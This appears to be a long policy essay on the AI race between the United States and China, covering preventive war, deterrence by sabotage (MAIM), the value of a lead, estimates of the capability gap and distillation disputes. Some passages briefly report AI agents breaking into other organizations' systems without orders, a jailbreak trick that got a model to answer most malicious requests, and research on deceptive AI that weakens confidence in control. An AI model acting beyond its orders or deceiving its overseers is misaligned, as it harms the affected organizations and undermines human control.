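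A decisive strategic advantage is the most extreme shift in power, because the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to about zero and may never recover. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when the state approaching AGI cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination. American statements have made that promise harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which China and Russia could reasonably take as a threat.

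Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may disagree about who would win. If two states each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 from the fighting, each will demand at least 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to make such disagreements more likely, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. A state might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems.

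### Would nuclear powers attack each other?

Losses from a war between the United States and China could far exceed 10 percent of the value of the prize. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed.

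An attack would not have to start with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Whether that gamble looks worthwhile depends on the chance that it escalates. If we ignore smaller costs, a state gains by attacking when

*q* < *s* × *d* × *r*

where *q* is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, *s* is the chance that it stops the rival's project, *d* is the chance that the project would otherwise bring domination, and *r* is how bad domination would be compared with nuclear war.

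Suppose a state considers domination by a rival half as bad as nuclear war, and thinks an attack on the rival's AI project has a 60 percent chance of success. If it is certain that the project will otherwise bring domination, it will accept up to a 30 percent risk of nuclear war. If it thinks the chance of domination is only 10 percent, it will accept no more than a 3 percent risk. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk a state will accept depends on what its leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

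A race can also make nuclear war more likely before anyone reaches AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways it could do so. Better intelligence analysis might reveal where a country keeps its missiles and submarines, making that country fear losing them in a surprise attack. Autonomous weapons might disable its command systems. Officers who rely on AI to decide faster would have less time to notice a false alarm or call the other side. These dangers exist without a race, but a race leaves governments less time to negotiate safeguards against them.

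Such a crisis is most likely over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Arms races were linked to war in earlier disputes, which gives their warning some support, though it is uncertain how much of that link is causal.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the reasons American advocates give for racing, but argue that they also make a race extremely dangerous. They take two assumptions from the advocates. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are well informed, act rationally and care most about their own survival. A state would have little to fear from losing the race if the first assumption were false, and its rivals might not race at all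 if the second were false.

The first assumption holds only if military power jumps suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But well-informed rivals who expect this have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would leave traces in energy use, construction and supply chains. Or its rivals might hold off from attacking because they expected to win the race, but that would require a very close race, in which nobody had enough of a lead to slow down for safety.

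If rivals can steal the project's results by spying, they keep pace and the United States gets no decisive advantage. Security strict enough to prevent this would give them more reason to use force. It might also require the project to gather its staff and computers in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of the AI it built. If the system could defeat every army on Earth, it could also defeat the state's own, and if progress were fast enough to leave all rivals behind, there would be little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the superintelligence were controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. A race would make it harder to hold them to account, because the project would have to be quick and secret.

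The three dangers come one after another, so a state has to survive all of them to win. If it has an 80 percent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses the usual order of each pair of payoffs, so reading it in the usual order gives a different game.) With these numbers, a state does better by holding back whenever it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. Even far from perfect verification could therefore be enough to make holding back the better choice.

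That threshold is so low because of the payoffs they chose. In the RAND game described earlier, it was 60 percent even when the danger was large. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that fears for its survival would go ahead. An American government close to building superintelligence believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the government stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. The government considers all these outcomes equally bad, so it believes going ahead halves the risk. For it to prefer stopping, an agreement would have to cut the 20 percent risk to below 10 percent.

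The Manhattan Trap is most convincing as a reply to people who are confident in both of its assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring gradual military gains can reject the first assumption and fear a preventive war less, but also has less reason to race.

### Would winning bring domination?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt a common view among advocates of racing, that whoever first crosses some threshold of AI capability gains power over everyone just below it. They think the size of the gap may matter more. If we number levels of capability, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

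A state may find it hard to gain a large lead in AI. Followers can learn from a leader's published models or steal its unpublished ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by leading states. A state also needs factories to turn better designs into large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been slower than progress in software. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull away, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would dominate.

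They show how each step of their argument changes the game. The numbers are one country's payoffs and are meant only to show which outcomes it prefers.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
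| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row, but this is true only in the strict sense. In that row, racing and holding back are equally good for a country if its rival holds back, and racing is better if its rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Only the last row is a stag hunt. Their case therefore depends heavily on how much the two countries could gain by cooperating, and they do not estimate how likely cooperation is. They also do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, though they think no rival is certain to and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

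Thirty years after his paper on the causes of war, Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He reasons that an attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared rival would need an enormous number of things to go right at once and could never test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its moves at random or deliver a bomb without missiles. Even a state with far better conventional forces could not safely invade a country that could still destroy several of the invader's cities.

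If Fearon is right, the commitment problem becomes much milder. In the disputed territory example, peace was possible as long as the declining state could expect at least 30 in the second year. A nuclear arsenal that nobody can disable might guarantee that much, since it would let the declining state resist demands on anything vital. Fearon thinks a state that reached AGI first would be unlikely to gain enough to justify a panicked arms race or a preventive attack. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. But he accepts that the race to keep nuclear forces safe from AI could itself be dangerous.

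Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's argument is strong against the kinds of attack he considers, but it cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of.

Leaders might also attack because of a danger that does not exist, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection. This also follows from the calculation above, because a state that wrongly believes its rival is about to disarm it has the same reason to strike as a state whose belief is correct.

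### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent a race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, no state would think a bid for superintelligence worth making, because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

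The case for MAIM relies on states' self-interest rather than on mutual trust or concern for humanity. A state has selfish reasons to stop a rival that might dominate it or lose control of its own AI system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think sabotage would cost states much less than an all-out race and would be less likely to fail.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. A state that starts a nuclear war risks losing its cities, while a state whose AI project is sabotaged loses mainly the project. If a state would gain 100 units from a successful bid for superintelligence and lose 20 from sabotage, the bid is worth making unless rivals have more than about an 83 percent chance of stopping it. Rivals with a 90 percent chance of detecting the project, and a 90 percent chance of then wrecking it, would stop it only 81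 percent of the time. If the punishment were a nuclear strike and the state would lose 10,000 units, a 1 percent chance of it would be enough to make the bid not worth making.

Each state also has to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but AI companies train more capable models all the time, and it is unclear which of them would count as a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A government that has never taken superintelligence seriously may not realize that it has done something that would provoke an attack.

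Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, offers a partial remedy in his essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection. He distinguishes a preventive strike from a threat that a group of states makes to enforce published safety and security standards. Under such standards, a state would know in advance what it must not do. But the state would first have to agree to the standards, or at least believe that the others meant to enforce them, and getting that far would take much of the work of negotiating a treaty.

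Hidden progress is a harder problem. Sabotage works best against large data centres, which satellites can see. But better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the hardware a given capability requires, and a state can spread the work over several sites. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect MAIM to slow AI progress for a time but not to stop it.

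The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. If AI helped projects fix their own security flaws, covert sabotage might stop working altogether, leaving missiles as the only option. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed the site held a dangerous system. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney state their conclusion in the title of their critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

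Better defences also create a problem for MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Mueller lists stronger protection as one of three ways to avert attacks on AI projects, along with threats of retaliation and reassurances such as openness or shared technology. Completed defences may deter an attack, but while a state is still building them, its rivals may want to strike before they lose the chance to stop the project. This is the same commitment problem that arises when a state is building up its army.

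None of this proves that MAIM would be worse than a race, which could also escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which is more likely to lead to nuclear war. They think deterrence might gain time for safety research and negotiation, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seemed close, but warn that the hostility it creates could ruin the negotiations.

### Would a faster race be safer?

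Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend to do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty is the main cause of such crises, reaching AGI sooner could make the world safer by shortening the period in which they can happen.

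Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. Governments could use it to forecast how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose systems made similar forecasts would be less likely to misunderstand each other. She accepts that the systems could make errors and that leaders might trust them too much, and she wants armed forces to agree on how to handle such failures.

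Shortening the uncertain period lowers the total risk if the hazard stays the same. But as with a slower transition, the total depends on both duration and hazard, so halving the period helps only if the faster race less than doubles the hazard.

Kreps considers the hazard limited because she assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. A race makes this less likely, since it gives each side reasons to hide what it can do. She admits that a side that is open may be at a disadvantage if the other is not. Her recommendation therefore combines speed with openness, and much of the benefit could come from openness alone.

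The arrival of AGI probably wouldn't end the uncertainty either. Rendall and colleagues cite some writers who think AGI is already here and many others who expect it within a decade. If states can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, they are unlikely to agree on who has it.

Brundage gives reasons to expect a faster race to increase the danger, though he does not answer Kreps directly. He fears a "flash war", an accidental war between automated militaries, and thinks even a hotline might be too slow to stop one. He points out that the Cold War became more stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, whereas the balance between AI developers can change within weeks. Political leaders might feel they had to attack at once or lose the chance.

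Their disagreement partly reflects different timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long uncertain period to shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, there is little time left to shorten, and how states handle the arrival of such AI matters much more than when it arrives.

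### What the United States and China could agree on

Rivals can ease the commitment problem if they can check that neither is about to gain a decisive advantage. But inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also see its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when the military form of a technology is easy to distinguish from the civilian form and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. General AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

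Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful in their own essay for the 2025 collection, where they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks, and they expect companies to join to get government contracts. In 2026 the problem looks closer to their description, since the companies nearest to superintelligence train each new model partly to sell it, and an inspector would have to tell the dangerous project from the commercial ones.

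Some narrower agreements don't require inspectors. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Brundage argues that each country gains if the other keeps its AI systems under human oversight and safe from thieves, just as each wants the other's nuclear weapons to be secure. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share methods for controlling AI, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

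On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi that month, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*. As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

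A channel for discussing AI incidents could prevent some accidental conflicts. American AI agents had already broken into other organizations' systems that summer without orders. If one did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for sabotage by the American government, and a quick, believable explanation could stop it from retaliating. The nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up only after the Cuban missile crisis, so the AI channel is early by comparison. But a state can use a hotline only to explain what has already happened. To reassure a rival that fears it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the state would have to accept limits on its most advanced projects and let the rival check them.

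## The case for racing to keep a lead

Limits of that kind help only if China accepts and follows them, and many people who take the dangers of AI seriously doubt that it would. Some of them conclude that the safest course is for the United States to get far enough ahead that it can slow down alone when it matters most without being overtaken. If they are right, racing could lower the risk of catastrophe.

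Supporters of racing assume that somebody will build advanced AI, so a country that holds back changes only who builds it. They think this matters because the winner decides how carefully to test the system and how to use the power it brings. A large lead would let the front-runner pause for months at the decisive stage, when AI is about to exceed human experts, and still finish first, whereas a close rival would force it to keep going.

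### Aschenbrenner's and Anthropic's versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published an early statement of this case in June 2024 in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, which dictators could use to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. He also thinks that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He most fears a tight race through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He argues that only a "healthy lead" would give democracies a margin of error.

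Anthropic makes a current version of this case in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026 that describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that such a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without adequate testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

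Aschenbrenner and Anthropic agree with opponents of racing that a close race is dangerous, but disagree about how to escape it. The public-information version of the Armstrong model supports their view that a lead is valuable.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, argues that the winner's caution matters. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, in which a common trick for getting round safeguards made one DeepSeek model comply with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence of a difference in protection against misuse, but much weaker evidence of which country would keep control of a superintelligence, and several American companies' models broke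 into other organizations' systems in 2026.

### The premises that critics reject

Kannegieter (2024), in *Lawfare*, questions Aschenbrenner's assumption that AGI is imminent. If AGI is decades away, a lead won now could disappear long before the decisive stage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* rejects the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Fearon also doubts this idea, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If it is wrong, there is less to fear from coming second.

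In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of how Aschenbrenner's forecasts turned out, Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner's plan for the government to take over the leading laboratories needs AI that stays controllable. Research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has since made that less certain. The winner's good intentions will not help if it cannot control its system.

The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* challenges the premise that the race will happen anyway. It argues that presenting AI as a matter of national survival, as Aschenbrenner does, makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The missile gap shows that this kind of framing can have that effect, though American companies would still compete with one another even if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

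It is also unclear whether China would ignore the dangers. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in *China's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for them. The delay shows that China's government can make companies wait, but not that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe, because the rules have mainly served political censorship.

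### Would a leader slow down?

In the Armstrong model, a leader uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real leader can use its lead for other things, such as profit or military power. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany turned out to be far behind, and the United States kept building missiles after learning it was ahead.

Anthropic chose to give up much of its lead by withholding Mythos, which is the best example on the other side, though it held back a release rather than research. Its November delay followed a poor quarter against OpenAI, so a comfortable lead did not make that pause possible.

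American officials have argued for keeping the country's lead over China, even though they disagree about how large it is. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States should make sure it kept its lead.

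Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organization, met the same attitude when she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. She writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is psychological, because people who hear that Chinese models are behind turn to China's other supposed advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. People also worry about losing talent, yet 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still worked at one in 2025.

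If Qian is right, a larger lead will not bring a slowdown, because the fear does not depend on the measured gap. Supporters could answer her by naming in advance the lead at which they would slow down and what they would then stop doing. Anthropic's paper sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months, but in its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, and the company does not say at what point the United States should start using it to slow down. The paper also describes the competition as having no finish line, which makes it harder to tell when the decisive stage has come.

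A national lead may also be of little use to the company that has to slow down. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Sihao Huang guessed that engineers at Google DeepMind worried much more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Chinese companies. If an American company is seven months ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American rival, it can slow down for only two months before that rival overtakes it. To slow down for the other five, the American companies would need an agreement or a law that bound them all. They would therefore still need to coordinate, though that may be easier within one country than between two.

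Many safety rules would barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the main American proposals as fairly light burdens, since they ask companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test for a few extreme dangers. This is a good reply to people who cite China as a reason to oppose any regulation, but it does not apply to pacing, which deliberately delays progress.

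### Speeding up now to slow down later

A leader that wants more time at the decisive stage may try to gain it by going faster now. Whether this works depends on how the rival responds.

Suppose that the leader is 24 months from AGI at today's pace, that its rival is 7 months behind, and that the last 6 of those 24 months are the decisive stage. The leader can reach that stage by keeping to today's pace or by working one and a half times as fast for the first 12 months. Either way, it then stretches out the decisive stage for as long as it can without letting the rival reach AGI first.

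| What happens | Leader reaches the decisive stage | Rival reaches AGI | Longest the leader can spend on the decisive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sprints | Month 18 | Month 31 | 13 months |
| Only the leader sprints | Month 12 | Month 31 | 19 months |
| Both sprint for 12 months | Month 12 | Month 25 | 13 months |

If the rival doesn't react, the leader gains six months for safety work on the most advanced systems, where Amodei thinks such work is most useful. If the rival matches the sprint, the leader gains nothing and everyone has six fewer months to prepare. If the rival then keeps up the faster pace, the leader has less than nine months for the decisive stage, which is worse than if it had never sprinted.

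The rival may speed up without deciding to, because it can learn from the leader's newest models as they come out. It may also speed up deliberately. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that, according to experts, tighter American restrictions give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips faster.

Anthropic replies that China had spent heavily on chips for years before the export controls, and that its chipmakers still lag far behind. Export controls also widen the lead by slowing China, so they do not bring AGI closer as faster development would. But they could make China more hostile, and a state that expects to fall permanently behind may consider a preventive attack.

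### Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130, and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. Since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the score of a leading American model, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in late March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 four months later, on 25 July.

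Companies release models at intervals, so the estimated gap between US and Chinese models depends on which ones are compared. That July, Qwen3 had still not matched the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in mid-April, a little over three months earlier. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing a follower's model with the leader's model that scored just below it overstates the gap, while comparing it with the one that scored just above understates it. He prefers to fit a smooth trend.

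Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145.1. At 14 points a year, that 8.9-point gap equals nearly eight months of progress. But the margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro alone covers about eight points, or almost seven months of progress, so a change of a month or two in the gap means little.

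Other estimates in months are mostly similar. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and thought the gap was widening. An independent index, however, showed it holding steady. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.

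The lead looks much smaller when measured in percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026).

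A small percentage difference can still represent months of work when both models score near the top of a test. If the LiveBench scores are out of 100, DeepSeek's model missed about 14 percent more points than Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that on a broader index in late November, the best American model scored 65 points and the best Chinese model 47. The index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which explains part of that gap.

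Release dates probably understate the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk therefore added about two months to the gap between release dates, which brought its estimate of the real gap to about nine months. In 2023, release dates overstated the lead, because Chinese companies had finished models that they could not yet release.

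### What a slowdown would cost

The ChinaTalk analysis argues that if the United States slowed down and China did not agree to, China would slow down anyway, because Chinese companies save time and money by following closely behind American ones. Many people assume instead that China would continue at the same speed until it took the lead. Without the help they get from following American companies, Chinese companies would be about 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

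In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the government limits American companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. The companies would lose a good part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. A company that loses half its computing power therefore loses much less than half its capability.

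According to figures that ChinaTalk takes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, which copying shortens by about 6.5 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. The table uses this rough estimate to show the lead that would remain once a cut had taken full effect, if China's computing power grew no faster than America's.

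| Computing power American companies keep | Advantage over China | Lead before copying | Lead if copying still wins back 6.5 months | Lead if copying wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

The last column may be more accurate for large cuts, since a follower has less to copy as it catches up. The lead also depends on the starting advantage, which the host of the ChinaTalk podcast episode *The Lithography Lever* put at 10 to 1 in the worst case. At that ratio, cutting American computing power in half would leave a lead of only about one month if copying still let the follower recover 6.5 months.

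In the second scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it. If Chinese companies gain six months by learning from American releases, and American companies hold back each model for an extra six months, the Chinese companies have nothing newer to learn from during that time.

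As with Mythos, such delays would give governments and companies more time to prepare for each model without slowing development inside the laboratories. But while American companies held back their new models, Chinese models would appear to be catching up in public rankings, even if the real gap stayed the same. Officials who judged the race by those rankings might then demand an end to the delays.

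### What could hand China the lead

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Amodei, who favours slowing down, partly agrees. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

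The disagreement with ChinaTalk is mainly about China's speed. Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and slows to half its present pace. If China continues at full pace, it catches up in 14 months. If China slows to three quarters of its pace because it has less to learn from, it catches up in 28 months, and if it slows to half, it never catches up.

Events in late 2026 suggest that China does depend on American models and chips. American companies had made their models harder to copy, and on 19 November a new rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, and that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months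 to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The report relies on unnamed sources, and losing access to American technology is different from following a leader that slows down. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that China would keep the same pace whatever happened in the United States.

The assumption most likely to fail over time is that China will remain short of chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the November rule would extend the American lead by about half a year if the government enforces it, but enforcement is uncertain. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI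 Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If DeepSeek succeeds, it will have shown that China can train a leading model without American chips, though China would still need enough of its own.

Money and chipmaking machines will affect how soon China can catch up with the United States in AI. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But China imported about 90 advanced chipmaking machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, argues that if imports continue at that rate, China could approach the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. A slowdown in AI development that lasted a few months could end long before then, but one that lasted many years might not.

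Automated research could reverse the conclusion much sooner. If the United States limited the use of AI to improve AI, and a Chinese company used it to double its pace of progress, a seven-month gap would close in seven months. Anthropic's own argument implies that this is less likely, because automated research also needs a lot of computing power, and China has little. But the danger grows if a few chips turn out to be enough, or if someone steals a model that an American company has held back.

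The length of the slowdown matters most. In Gan's model, most of the safety improvement depended on a delay of more than four years. If China kept its pace, a real American lead of nine months would cover less than a fifth of that, and even the 24 months at the top of Anthropic's target would cover less than half. A delay that long would require China to slow down as well.

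## Disputes over copying, theft and trade secrets

American AI companies say that their Chinese rivals keep up partly by copying them. If they are right, stopping the copying would lengthen the American lead without anyone developing AI faster, and a longer lead could leave more time for safety work. But trying to stop it could make China more hostile and companies on both sides more secretive, and either could make the race more dangerous.

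### What distillation is

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. Google researchers introduced the method in 2015, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, says distillation now usually means putting questions to the teacher and using its answers as training data. A developer can also have the teacher clean up training data or grade the student's answers, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

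Much distillation is ordinary practice. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series, and academics often train small models on the outputs of commercial ones. Distillation becomes adversarial when a developer does it against the owner's terms, for instance to build a competing product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading American companies, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that adversarial distillation can reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures.

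CNAS uses a narrower definition, which covers only unauthorized copying for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. This excludes unauthorized copying by one American company of another's models, which does happen. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against Sam Altman that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

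Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model. Toner stresses that a developer cannot steal a whole model this way, because distillation does not give it the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

### What the companies alleged

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that on 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to extract results from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get round its access restrictions and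 collect its models' outputs.

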